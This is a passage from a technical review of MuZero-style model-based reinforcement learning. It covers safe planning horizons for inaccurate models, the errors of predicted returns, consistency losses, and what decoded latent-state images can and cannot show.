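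The theorem makes an exception for value-equivalent models that give every policy its true value. Such a model ranks all policies correctly, however strange its transitions are. The Four Rooms model with diagonal moves is one example. A model that is correct only for deterministic policies might rank two stochastic policies in the wrong order, but its best policy would still be optimal. A model that is exploitable in this sense can therefore still be safe for planning.

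#### The safe horizon

Because small inversions hardly matter, the paper also defines a weaker condition. A model is ε-exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the environment, and the two policies' values differ by more than ε in both the model and the environment. Whether this can happen depends on how accurate the model's transitions are and how far ahead the agent plans.

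Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the real and the predicted next-state probabilities, over all states and actions. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no possible next state in common. Let the effective horizon be h = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for a discount of 0.9. For rewards between 0 and 1, the model's value for any policy differs from the real one by at most

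$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

An inversion of more than ε on both sides requires B to be greater than ε, since the two policies' errors together have to cover both gaps. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon:

$$H = \frac{(1+\epsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)^2+4\epsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

If the effective horizon is no longer than H, the model is not ε-exploitable on any set of policies. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 20 and H is 11. So a model whose transition probabilities are wrong by at most 1% allows planning with a discount of up to about 0.909, if one accepts inversions as large as the maximum single-step reward.

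MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997 corresponds to an effective horizon of about 333 steps. With ε = 1, δ must be at most about 0.000009 under the formula. This standard is strict because total returns could be as high as 333. But even if inversions of a tenth of that range are acceptable, δ must be below about 0.0003. No learned model of a complex game is likely to meet either requirement for every state and action.

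The paper proves that the formula is exact in the worst case, using a two-state environment in which the model swaps the effects of the two actions. Inversions can be much smaller in typical cases. In four comparisons of three-state models at a discount of 0.9, the formula gave upper bounds between 5.6 and 8.8, while the largest actual inversions were 0, 0, 0.66 and 4.35. One of the models with no inversion mixed the real transition probabilities with 30% uniform noise, which changed the values but kept the order of the policies.

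For a value-equivalent model, δ is nearly useless. In the s, x, y example, the real next state after a is certainly x and the predicted one is certainly y, so δ is 1, its maximum. The formula then reduces to H = 1 + ε. With an effective horizon of 10 and rewards of up to 10, it rules out only inversions larger than 90, though the actual inversion is 4.5. A model that predicts the wrong background image at every step but is otherwise perfect also has a δ of 1, yet it gives every policy its true value, so a bound on transition error can't distinguish this harmless model from one that misleads the planner.

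The paper's assumptions also limit what its results mean for MuZero. They require finitely many states and actions, and every state must be reachable. The discount factor must be below 1, which excludes MuZero's undiscounted board games. The model and the environment must also share their states and reward function. MuZero learns its rewards, and its latent states have no fixed correspondence to those of the game, so δ is undefined for it.

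## MuZero's value predictions compared with the real environment

Predicted returns can be checked against the real environment even where predicted transitions can't. He et al. checked them for trained MuZero agents in three games, then ran a search on the same models to measure how much the errors harmed planning.

### The same actions in the model and in the game

The experiment used Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In Lunar Lander, it fires engines to land a spacecraft safely. The experiment used a deterministic version of Lunar Lander because MuZero was originally designed for games without chance or hidden information.

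He and colleagues trained 30 agents for Cart Pole, 30 for Lunar Lander and 20 for Breakout, although their settings table lists only ten random seeds for Breakout. They saved each agent's networks at several points in training so they could test early models as well as finished ones. The models for the two simpler games were very small by MuZero's standards, with latent states of 8 numbers in Cart Pole and 10 in Lunar Lander.

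Each test starts from a situation that the agent reaches in ordinary play. The model and the simulator run the same actions from there, and the gap between their returns is the value prediction error defined earlier. For a whole policy π, the error is the gap between average returns:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[G(a)-\hat{G}(a)\right]\right|$$

Here a is a sequence of actions that π would take in the real game, G(a) is its real return, and Ĝ(a) is the return the model predicts for it.

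The absolute value is taken after averaging, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a policy chooses between two sequences with equal probability, and the model's predicted return is 3 too high for one and 3 too low for the other. The policy's error is then 0, but a planner comparing the two sequences would get the difference between their returns wrong by 6. Both versions of the measure also discard the sign of the error, so the results can't show how often the models overestimated a plan's return, the kind of error that leads to model exploitation.

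The comparison covers only the rewards that g predicts. In a real MuZero search, every branch ends with a value from the prediction network f. When the discount factor is near 1, that value can make up most of the estimate for a short branch. A model could therefore do well in this comparison and still produce bad search estimates because the values at the ends of branches are wrong.

### Accuracy on and off the behaviour policy

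The easiest test for a model is to evaluate the policy that collected its data. He and colleagues ran this test over horizons up to the number of steps the model was unrolled in training, which was 10 in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. The error in the model's value predictions was close to zero over the shortest horizons and grew steadily with horizon length. These are fitting errors, since the training loss covers all of these steps.

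Some of the growth in error comes from the measure itself. If every predicted reward were 0.01 too high, the error would be 0.01 after one step and nearly 0.1 after ten, even if the latent states had not got progressively worse. The growth is consistent with the usual explanation, that small mistakes compound as a model runs on its own output, but doesn't prove that explanation.

A planner also has to evaluate actions that the agent rarely takes. For sampled states, He and colleagues tested every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 actions in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Cart Pole has two available actions and Lunar Lander has four, so both games had 256 sequences per state. They ranked the sequences in each state by their probability under the behaviour policy and averaged the errors at each rank. Less likely sequences had larger average errors in all three games and at every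 stage of training they examined. The pattern seemed to become clearer with training, perhaps because the behaviour policy became more deterministic.

Lack of data is the natural explanation, but the rewards may also contribute. Once an agent has learned to land, it rarely crashes, so most crashes are in the sequences it avoids. A crash carries a large penalty, so a model that mistimes one makes a large absolute error even if its relative error is no larger. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. In either case, a planner that considers unlikely sequences has to rely on predictions with larger errors.

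No sensible agent would choose many of those 256 sequences, so the third test used only policies that the agents had actually followed. It measured the error of the model from one point in training on the behaviour policy from another. The starting states always came from the model's own stage of training, so only the actions could be unfamiliar.

Every model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn visibly different rewards. When He and colleagues extended the test to 50 steps in all three games, the errors became much larger and the mismatch between models and policies grew.

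This is the most troubling of the three results for planning, because an agent improves by finding policies better than its current one, and deeper search can't help if the model predicts the wrong returns for those policies. The test also suggests that a store of old games protects a model less than one might hope, since the later models were less accurate on earlier policies than on their own.

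### Planning with the same models

Errors in predicted returns can't show how well a model supports planning, because wrong values do no harm if the best plan still ranks first. The search's own estimate of its plan can't show this either. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that a search that improves its objective using approximate values isn't guaranteed to produce a better result in the real environment. He et al. therefore measured the returns that agents earned when they acted on their searches.

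The researchers changed MuZero's search so that its success would depend on the learned dynamics. At the end of each branch, they replaced the value network's estimate with a random rollout, which continues the branch with random actions and adds up the rewards. The planning horizon was 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. They ran this search with the trained policy prior and with a uniform prior. As a control, they ran both versions with the true simulator in place of the learned model.

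| Game | Learned model with a uniform prior | Learned model with the policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree after some training, but far less well than with the simulator | Beat the prior acting alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Beat the prior acting alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Failed completely | Improved with more simulations, but never beat the prior acting alone |

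Even where planning with the learned model beat the prior, the gain was small compared with the gain from the same search using the simulator. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior also reduced performance more with the learned model than with the simulator, and extra simulations did little to narrow the gap. These two games give good evidence that model errors limited the planner, since the search with the simulator also used random rollouts.

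The Breakout results are harder to interpret because removing the prior hurt search with the learned model no more than it hurt search with the simulator. Part of the failure may therefore come from unguided search with random rollouts, regardless of the model.

The test is also harsher than MuZero's normal working conditions. The Lunar Lander model was unrolled for 10 steps in training, but the test rollouts could run to 128 steps and used random actions, the kind it predicts worst. In both Lunar Lander and Breakout, the unmodified agents performed substantially better with search than without it throughout training. Their search used the value network, which let it end each branch before the dynamics model had to run as far as in the test rollouts. The value network probably supplied much of the benefit in Breakout, though the experiment did not measure its share.

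### How the policy prior limits the damage

In Cart Pole, He and colleagues tested whether the policy prior protects the search from model errors, using models trained for 2,000 steps. They recorded the action sequences that the search simulated and compared each sequence's predicted return with its real return. With the trained prior, the search stayed closer to the actions the prior favoured, and the prediction errors were smaller than with a uniform prior. This is direct evidence that the prior reduces errors by keeping the search near those actions, but it comes from one simple game at one early stage of training.

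The strength of the restraint follows from MuZero's selection rule, in which each visit to an action reduces the influence of its prior. If the values stay fixed, the scores of the actions end up roughly equal after many simulations. Calling this common score α and solving for an action's share of the visits gives

$$\frac{N_a}{N}\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}\cdot\frac{P_a}{\alpha-Q_a}$$

where the other symbols mean the same as in the selection rule.

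In a hypothetical position with two actions, the prior gives 95% to a familiar action, whose estimated value of 0.5 is correct, and 5% to an unfamiliar action, whose value the model estimates at 0.7 when it is really 0.3. After 50 simulations, the unfamiliar action has about 28% of the visits, compared with about 72% under a uniform prior. After 800 simulations with the original prior, its share reaches about 79%, because the factor c/√N shrinks as the search grows. The prior therefore limits the effect of the overestimate much more in a short search than in a long one, unless the extra simulations reach accurate values that lower the 0.7 estimate.

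The restraint applies equally to an unfamiliar action that really is better. He and colleagues describe the resulting planning as conservative and compare it to methods for learning from fixed datasets, which also discourage actions that the data don't cover. A more selective approach penalises uncertainty itself. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026), which plans for continuous control, can subtract an uncertainty penalty when it recomputes the policy's training targets, so that the policy learns actions that the networks were trained on. How well this pessimism works varies by task.

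### What planning contributes to MuZero

If planning with the model improves the policy so little, MuZero's success needs another explanation. He and colleagues speculate that the model's main role may be to give the agent a richer representation of values and policies. To predict rewards and values several actions ahead, the networks have to build latent states that contain information about the future, which could improve the policy and value estimates even if the search added nothing. They compare this role to model-free planning, in which a network has a structure that resembles planning but learns only from ordinary value and policy losses.

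Earlier experiments in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) help to assess this idea. The experiments removed MuZero's search from different parts of the algorithm on eight tasks: Ms. Pacman, its simplified version Minipacman, the Atari game Hero, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 by 9 board, and control of three simulated bodies (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). In the table below, 0% is the score of an untrained agent and 100% is the score of full MuZero. A one-step lookahead computed the training targets in the variants that did not use deep search for them.

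| Deep search computes training targets | Search picks actions during training | Search picks actions at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. An agent that trained with search and then acted from its policy prior alone kept a median of 90.3% of the full score. Go and Acrobot were exceptions, with scores falling to 55.5% and 32.6% without search at test time.

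Replacing deep search with a one-step lookahead in the training targets lowered the median from 90.3% to 66.7%, and the score in Sokoban fell to zero. This is evidence against the strongest version of the representation idea, in which the model matters only for the latent states it produces, because the change should then have had little effect.

However, MuZero got much of the benefit from searching only a few steps ahead. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the depth of the search tree during training, performance changed little on most tasks, and two steps were enough for reasonable performance even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman but hurt in Minipacman. Shallow search plausibly works so well because, in the return comparison, the models' errors were close to zero over the first few steps on familiar actions, so MuZero may get most of its benefit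 from the accurate part of the model.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the learned model in trained agents with the true simulator, keeping the prior and the value network. The median improvement was only about 2 percentage points. Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled with 625 simulations per move, but in that game the simulator has information hidden from the player, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. So for a well-trained agent in a familiar game, errors in the learned dynamics usually reduce performance only slightly. The gap between the learned model and the simulator was much wider in the Delft experiments of He and colleagues, who removed the value network.

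Longer searches with the learned model did not help overall. At 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points below the baseline, which used between 10 and 50 simulations. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that compounding model errors may be the cause. The decline was clearer when they tested Minipacman agents in a kind of maze the agents had not trained on. With the learned model, more search helped slightly up to 125 simulations, and then performance dropped sharply. With the simulator, performance began to decline only at 3,125 simulations.

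The decline also occurred with the simulator, so the learned dynamics were not the only problem. The clearest evidence came from breadth-first search, which ignores the policy prior and tries all actions at one depth before going deeper. Performance collapsed with both the learned model and the simulator, and with the simulator the value network was the only learned component the search used. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each of the five actions once. Picking the action with the highest value then gave much worse results than following the prior.

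Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the value network makes larger errors after actions that the policy rarely takes. The missing prior may not explain the whole collapse, because their breadth-first search also used the highest value found beneath an action instead of the average, which favours overestimates. Still, search without the prior failed in their test, which used perfect dynamics and a learned value network, and also in the planning tests with random rollouts, which used learned dynamics and no value network. The prior therefore seems to protect MuZero from errors in both the learned dynamics and the value network.

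In five of their eight tasks, Hamrick and colleagues added a loss that trained the model to predict observations as well. Early learning was faster in all five except Humanoid, but final performance changed little. The exception was Acrobot, where an agent that used search only to compute training targets earned no reward with the ordinary model and some with the observation loss. Acrobot's rewards are sparse, so its reward targets constrain the dynamics very little. The freedom to get observations wrong probably hurt the agent there, but it seems to have been mostly harmless in the other tasks.

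### Limits of the comparison and later tests

He and colleagues took measurements in three deterministic games, two of them very simple, and mostly looked 4 to 10 steps ahead. They did not test the board games at which MuZero is strongest, where results could be better. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), which decodes latent states into boards, also found that predicted values in Gomoku stayed accurate up to ten steps past the end of a game.

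Without a simulator that can restore a saved state, an agent gets one real return for each situation, and only for the actions it chose. Its model tends to be most accurate for those actions, so a check based on ordinary operating records would probably overestimate the model's accuracy during planning, when the agent also evaluates other actions.

Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, proposed a check that needs no simulator. An agent can estimate a situation's value directly from its value network, or by unrolling the model for one or more steps and adding the predicted rewards to the value estimate at the last step. If the model and values are correct, all these estimates agree, so disagreement reveals an error. But the estimates can also agree when the model is wrong. In the earlier example with states s, x and y, every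 estimate of the behaviour policy's value at s is 4.5 despite the wrong transition, so the check would miss the problem. Taking action a and then right in the real game would reveal an error of 9.

The findings also apply only to MuZero with its original losses. He and colleagues trained their Breakout agents with the code of EfficientZero, a later variant that learns from far less data, but left out its improvements, including a consistency loss. They suggest that such a loss, or one that reconstructs observations, might help a model generalise when data are scarce. Their results date from 2023 and the conference version from 2024. He, Moerland and colleagues released the evaluation scripts that December in *Code associated with the publication* (2024). As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the return comparison on plain MuZero or its later variants.

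The closest follow-up is Popovici's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero*, which He and Oliehoek supervised. Popovici trained agents on about 100,000 interactions with each of three Atari games. Adding a consistency loss raised the average score in Pong and Breakout but lowered it in Ms. Pacman, while adding a reconstruction loss didn't improve the score in any of the three. The averages are uncertain because each version had only ten runs in Pong and five in each of the other games, and one exceptional run accounted for much of the plain agent's average score in Breakout. Popovici measured only game scores, so it remains unknown whether the consistency loss made the predicted returns more accurate.

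## MuZero's latent states decoded into boards and screens

A wrong return shows that a model has failed but not what it got wrong, so researchers have compared MuZero's unrolled states with encoded ones and trained decoders to turn both into pictures.

### Two paths for the same run

In an early comparison, *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues trained small MuZero agents on Cart Pole and MountainCar. In MountainCar, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it can climb out. The real state is two numbers, the car's position and velocity, while the latent states had four or eight. They plotted the latent states using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of points varies most.

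The encoded states in MountainCar formed a stretched and folded copy of the real grid of positions and velocities. The encoder placed situations close together when the car could move quickly between them, and it separated situations that had similar positions and velocities but very different values. It had therefore learned a good deal about how the car moves, although its training targets came only from rewards and searches.

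De Vries and colleagues plotted a successful run as two paths through the latent space. For one path, they encoded every observation with h. For the other, they encoded only the first observation and then applied g with the same actions. The paths should coincide if g predicts the states that h would produce, but they separated, and the states unrolled with g occupied a completely different region. The same thing happened repeatedly in other experiments.

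Nearly all these unrolled states would count as hallucinated if judged by their distance from the matching encoded states, but the agents could still use them. In a "blindfold" test, an agent received real observations only at fixed intervals and acted on unrolled states in between. All the MountainCar agents, including those trained with the original MuZero losses, kept solving the task with up to 10 steps between observations, although training had unrolled their models for only three. The test used a single run per setting on an easy task. Still, it shows that an unrolled state can support good decisions even when it is far from the matching encoded state, as one would expect if g and h store similar information in different coordinates.

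De Vries and colleagues thought that the mismatch could make planning unstable and waste data, since whatever f learns about encoded states may not carry over to unrolled ones. They tried two extra training terms. One trains a decoder to recover the real observation from each unrolled state. The other is an early consistency loss:

$$\sum_{k}\left\lVert s_{t+k}^{0}-s_t^{k}\right\rVert^2$$

Training adjusts the networks to reduce this sum while treating the encoded state $s_{t+k}^0$ as fixed, so the unrolled state moves towards the encoded one.

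Neither term helped on Cart Pole, where MuZero solved the task in about 75% of runs. On MountainCar, both terms sped up learning, especially the consistency loss, but plain MuZero eventually reached the same score. With the consistency loss, the two plotted paths stayed close together, and one blindfolded agent managed 200 steps between observations. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the results differed because Cart Pole gives a reward at every step, while MountainCar gives one only at the goal, which leaves the dynamics much less constrained.

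### The consistency loss in EfficientZero and later systems

EfficientZero made the consistency loss a standard addition to MuZero. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced EfficientZero in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* and designed it to learn Atari games from about two hours of play. They argued that rewards, values and policies provide too little information to train a dynamics network on so little data. An encoded state is a much richer target because it has hundreds of numbers or more.

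Their version borrows from SimSiam, a method for learning image features by making two altered copies of a picture produce matching outputs. A small network P₁ projects both the unrolled and the encoded state into another space, and a second network P₂ processes only the unrolled side. The loss is

$$-\cos\Big(P_2\big(P_1(s_t^k)\big),\;\mathrm{sg}\big[P_1(s_{t+k}^0)\big]\Big)$$

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The symbol sg marks the side that training treats as fixed. This asymmetry discourages an easy but useless solution in which h gives every observation the same latent state. EfficientZero applies the loss to each of five unrolled steps, with a weight of 2, compared with 1 for the policy loss and 0.25 for the value loss.

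The formula compares only the directions of the two latent states after projection, so the states don't have to be equal. P₂ could also, in principle, learn to undo a constant difference between unrolled and encoded states. The loss mainly penalises unrolled states that lack information P₁ extracts from the encoded ones.

Removing this loss hurt EfficientZero more than removing either of its other two changes. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's score, the mean over 26 games fell from 1.943 to 0.881 and the median from 1.090 to 0.340. Scores fell in 21 of the games. The exact size of these drops is less certain, because an agent without the loss scored 237 in Breakout in the main comparison and 12 in another comparison with slightly shorter training.

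These scores don't show that more accurate planning caused the improvement, because the loss also trains the encoder, and better features would help the policy even without search. Ye and colleagues note that their loss closely resembles one in SPR, which was the best earlier agent on the same benchmark and did not plan with its model.

Later tests showed that the benefit of the consistency loss depends on the task. *LightZero* (2023), which compares many MuZero variants in one code base, found the loss critical for learning Pong from images but only slightly useful in Lunar Lander, where the agent receives a short list of numbers. In tic-tac-toe, the loss stayed large throughout training, so the unrolled states never matched the encoded ones, and adding the loss made no critical difference to play. Bad settings could stop an agent from learning altogether. Popovici varied the loss's weight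 from 0.5 to 16 in Pong and found that scores rose and fell irregularly, with peaks at 2 and 8.

The loss can also align the dynamics with a bad target. *UniZero* (2024) tested MuZero with a consistency loss on Pong. The agent learned quickly when the encoder received the last four screens, but failed to learn the game within 500,000 steps when the encoder received only the current screen. A single screen does not show where the ball is heading, so the loss trains the unrolled state to match an encoding that lacks this information. *UniZero* uses a transformer, a network that can refer back to earlier latent states and actions, so that each latent state does not have to contain the whole history.

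A small consistency loss therefore shows that g agrees with h, but it gives little evidence about whether either represents what matters in the game.

### Boards and screens after up to 20 imagined steps

Latent states of realistic size are harder to plot than those of MountainCar, but a decoder can turn them into images. In the most detailed study of this kind, *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues trained agents on Go on a 9 by 9 board, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. In Gomoku, two players take turns placing stones on a 15 by 15 board, and the first to get five in a row wins.

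The models were much smaller than DeepMind's, with two or three residual blocks (groups of layers) instead of 16. Searches during training used 16 simulations per move in board games and 18 on Atari. As in the original, training unrolled the model for five steps. The decoder was trained jointly with the rest of the model, on both encoded and unrolled states. Its loss had a weight of 1 in board games and 25 on Atari. Only the Atari agents also used EfficientZero's consistency loss.

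Guei and colleagues unrolled each model along games the agent had played and compared the decoded images with the real board or screen after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. They also decoded the state encoded directly from the observation at the same moment, which helps to separate the dynamics network's errors from those already present without unrolling.

| Game | Decoded from encoded states | Decoded from unrolled states |
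|---|---|---|
| Go | Stones accurate | Accurate for a few steps, blurred by 20 |
| Gomoku | Some blurred stones in wrong places | Accurate for a few steps, blurred by 20 |
| Breakout | Outlines mostly right, ball missing | Paddle, bricks and score can blur |
| Ms. Pacman | Moving objects unclear | Pacman, ghosts and score can blur |
| Pong | Ball visible but blurred | Ball and score can blur |

The difference between board games and Atari grew with longer unrolling. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards followed the general course of the real game even when the model received only the starting position and the list of moves. On Atari, the decoded screens stayed close to the real ones after five steps, the longest unroll used in training, but not when the model ran from the start of the game.

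Part of this difference comes from game length, because a Gomoku game usually ends within 30 to 40 moves, while an Atari game can last hundreds of steps or more. But the Atari images were also worse after the same number of steps. Guei and colleagues attribute this to visual complexity, though the games' dynamics may matter as much. In Gomoku, the action is the point where the new stone goes, so a model can get the next board right by adding one stone to the last one. In Breakout, knowing the action is almost no help in predicting where the ball and bricks will be. We can't separate these explanations using results from these five games, and the board-game and Atari agents also had different losses and network sizes.

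Pictures of a few positions could be unrepresentative, so Guei and colleagues also measured average errors in observations, latent states, policies, values and rewards over 500 games from the end of training and 500 from the beginning. Errors generally grew as the model unrolled further, and were larger on the early games, whose positions the final agent rarely reaches. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, they levelled off after about 100 steps. In Go, the model predicted the first player's moves better than the second player's. In Pong, the reward error spiked regularly because the model predicted points at slightly the wrong moments.

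The value error in these measurements is the difference between f's output for an unrolled state and its output for the matching encoded state, so it is zero if f is wrong about both in the same way. All the sequences also came from the agents' own play, where the return comparison had found MuZero's models to be most accurate.

Adding the decoder also changed the kind of model under study. The decoder's loss covers all five unrolled steps, so it penalizes a misplaced stone even if the stone affects no reward, value or policy target. The original MuZero's loss would not penalize that error. The clear boards therefore show that a MuZero-like network can learn to predict positions when its training includes them, but not that the original MuZero did.

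### Imagined moves after the game has ended

Guei and colleagues also decoded part of a search tree from the end of a Gomoku game. The decoder drew the legal positions in the tree accurately, but its images of impossible positions were blurred. In one impossible position, the search had placed a stone on an occupied point. In several others, it had continued after Black had won.

These states are hallucinated in the strict sense, because the rules don't allow such positions. They are common near the end of a game, when the search runs out of legal continuations, and larger searches contain more of them.

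In one of these branches, White completed five in a row after Black had already done so. The predicted value still favoured Black, whereas a model that only counted lines of five might have changed its prediction. To check this more widely, Guei and colleagues unrolled 500 games from the first move to 100 steps past the last. The values stayed close to the true result for about 10 steps past the end, then became less accurate.

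This is some of the clearest evidence in the experiments on MuZero that hallucinated states can be harmless, and it helps to explain how MuZero can search without using the game's rules inside the tree. But this case is easy because the model has to preserve only who won after a game ends, while in the middle of a game the value depends on where the stones are.

Illegal moves in mid-game are harder to assess. If a search places a stone on an occupied point at move 12, the predicted value can't be compared with a real result, because the rules forbid the move. The value matters only if it makes the branch attractive enough to affect the choice at the root, and the study didn't measure whether it does.

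### Whether averaging cancels the errors

Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero is strong despite these inaccuracies because its search averages values. If the values of some unrolled states are too high and others too low, the average over the states below an action may be nearly right.

They tested this by averaging the predicted values over N consecutive unrolled states and comparing that with the same average over encoded states. For Go and Gomoku they used N = 1, 15 and 30, the average depths of search trees with 1, 400 and more than 10,000 simulations. In Go, the error was much lower for 15 or 30 states than for one. Gomoku was similar, though the error settled at around 0.2, on a scale where a loss is −1 and a win is 1. In Pong, averaging made no difference. Guei and colleagues conclude that the Pong model consistently overestimates or consistently underestimates values, to a limited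 extent.

They then add a theoretical argument based on UCT, an older rule for tree search. UCT treats each action as a slot machine with an unknown average payout $\mu_i$ and is certain to find the best one in the long run. If every payout contains an error, the average after $n_i$ visits is

$$\bar X_i=\mu_i+\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\delta_{i,t}$$

If the last term goes to zero for every action, the search still finds the best action.

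This is correct, but it depends heavily on the condition, and in Pong the errors did not average to zero. A constant error may do no harm there if all actions share it, but the study did not compare errors between actions. In Gomoku, an error that stays near 0.2 can reverse the order of two moves whose true values differ by less than 0.2.

Averages also shrink slowly when errors are related. Suppose the errors have mean zero and standard deviation σ, and every pair has correlation ρ. The average of n of them then has a standard deviation of

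$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With n = 100, averaging reduces the error to 0.1σ if the errors are uncorrelated, but only to about 0.51σ if their correlation is 0.25. In the second case, more visits cannot bring it below 0.5σ. Errors in a search tree are likely to be correlated, because g computes all the states in a branch from the same earlier state. If that state is missing a stone, every position below it is probably missing the same stone. Evaluating the same state again doesn't help either, because the networks are deterministic.

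The search also affects how much each error counts in the average. Guei and colleagues averaged values along games whose moves were already fixed, whereas a search visits a branch more often when its predicted value is high. Suppose two continuations are both worth 0.5, and the model rates them at 0.7 and 0.3. The errors cancel if the search visits both equally, but if it gives 80% of its visits to the higher-rated one, the average is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Longer searches can make this worse by concentrating the visits further.

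Two-player games may offer some protection from this. At the opponent's turns, the search favours moves that look good for the opponent, so it tends to select underestimates of the agent's return. In a single-player game, every choice in the tree favours overestimates. This could be one reason large searches work better in board games, though the experiments didn't test it.

Guei and colleagues tested how the number of simulations affects play, setting each agent's performance at 400 simulations per move to 100%. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, where the agent already scored nearly the maximum. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once searches reached thousands of simulations. The baseline of 400 was already more than 20 times the number used in training, so performance fell only when searches were far larger than those in training.

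Search improved play in the two games with clearer decoded boards and eventually hurt it in the two with the worst decoded screens, a pattern fairly consistent with the decoded images. But Guei and colleagues did not repeat the searches with a perfect simulator, so errors in the value network could explain some of the decline, as they may have in Hamrick and colleagues' Minipacman mazes.

The games also differ in how much search helps during training. *MiniZero* (2023), which describes the software that Guei and colleagues used, trained related agents on 57 Atari games. Fewer simulations gave better results in Gravitar, while Asterix, Private Eye and Surround needed more. The accuracy of the dynamics is only one possible cause of such differences.

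### What a decoded image can prove

When a decoder learns together with the model, its loss changes the latent states as well as the decoder. With large decoder weights, occasional spikes in this loss seriously damaged the agents' play, so Guei and colleagues had to limit the size of the decoder's updates. With those limits, the agents played about as well as ones without a decoder. Average returns in Breakout were 359 with the decoder and 383 without it, and those in Ms. Pacman were 4,529 and 3,733. These scores suggest that the decoder didn't weaken the agents' play, but two agents can play equally well with very different latent states.

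The decoded images can also be misleading. The Breakout agent's encoded states decoded into screens without a ball, yet the agent averaged 359 points, which it could hardly have done without information about the ball. The latent state most likely contained that information, and the decoder failed to draw it. A ball covers only a few of the screen's 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out adds very little to the average pixel error that the decoder minimises. Similarly, the blur in decoded images of impossible Gomoku positions may reflect the model's uncertainty, as Guei and colleagues suggest, or may appear just because the decoder was never trained on such positions.

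A clear image shows that the decoder could produce the picture from the latent state, but the value network might ignore the same information. The decoder can also reproduce walls, borders and other fixed scenery that it learned during training, whatever the latent state contains.

Guei and colleagues' tests of different loss weights give the best evidence that an agent can plan well even when its decoded images are poor. They trained eight Go agents and eight Breakout agents, one for each setting. Scores varied without a clear trend, but the images changed a great deal. In Breakout, the decoded screens were mostly wrong at decoder weights of 15 or less, yet the highest-scoring agent, with an average of 384, had a weight of 1. In Go, misplaced stones appeared only at weights below 1, and the strongest agent had a weight of 0.1. With only one agent per setting, the top agents' leads may be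 luck, but clearer images did not bring better play.

Training a decoder afterwards on a frozen model avoids the first of these problems, because the decoder can't alter the model. Ye and colleagues did this for two versions of EfficientZero, one with the consistency loss and one without. The decoder reconstructed the screen well from encoded states in both versions. From unrolled states, it recovered the basic picture in the version with the consistency loss, but without that loss the images were unrecognisable over the five steps shown.

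This is better evidence about what the standard MuZero losses produce, and it agrees with the separate regions that de Vries and colleagues found. It may also explain why Guei and colleagues got much clearer images from unrolled states. They suggest their larger decoder weight was responsible, but joint training itself could account for much of the difference, because Ye and colleagues' decoder had no influence on their model.

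The unrolled states may still contain the information missing from the unrecognisable images. Ye and colleagues describe their decoder as learning to recover an observation from its encoded state, and they interpret its failure on unrolled states as evidence of a shift between the two kinds of latent state. A decoder trained on one representation can fail on another that contains the same information.

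A second decoder, trained only on the frozen model's unrolled states and the screens that actually followed, could help distinguish these cases. If it also failed, the information would probably be missing or very hard to extract. If it succeeded, the unrolled states would contain enough to reconstruct the screen, but a powerful decoder might be doing some of the prediction itself. For example, an unrolled state could preserve only the starting position and the list of actions, and the decoder could compute the resulting screen from them. A small decoder would reduce this risk.

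To test whether the planner uses a decoded feature, researchers would have to change that feature in the latent state and see whether the predicted values and policies change as they should. For example, they could alter the latent state until the decoded board shows one fewer black stone, then check whether Black's predicted chances fall. None of these studies did this, but others could try it with the trained models that Guei and colleagues have published on the *Demystifying MuZero Planning* project page.

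## Chance events and information the model does not carry

Schrittwieser and colleagues made MuZero's dynamics network deterministic. This suits Go, where a move has a single result, but in backgammon the next position also depends on the dice. Hidden information has the same effect, because a card that the agent can't see is effectively random until someone turns it over.

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with equal probability. A deterministic model has to represent both outcomes with one latent state, and the best value it can give that state is 5. An agent that takes the action many times will receive an average of about 5, but neither outcome is worth 5. The latent state is hallucinated, even though its value is accurate on average. It may be a blend that matches no situation in the game, or it may match a real situation that this action never produces.

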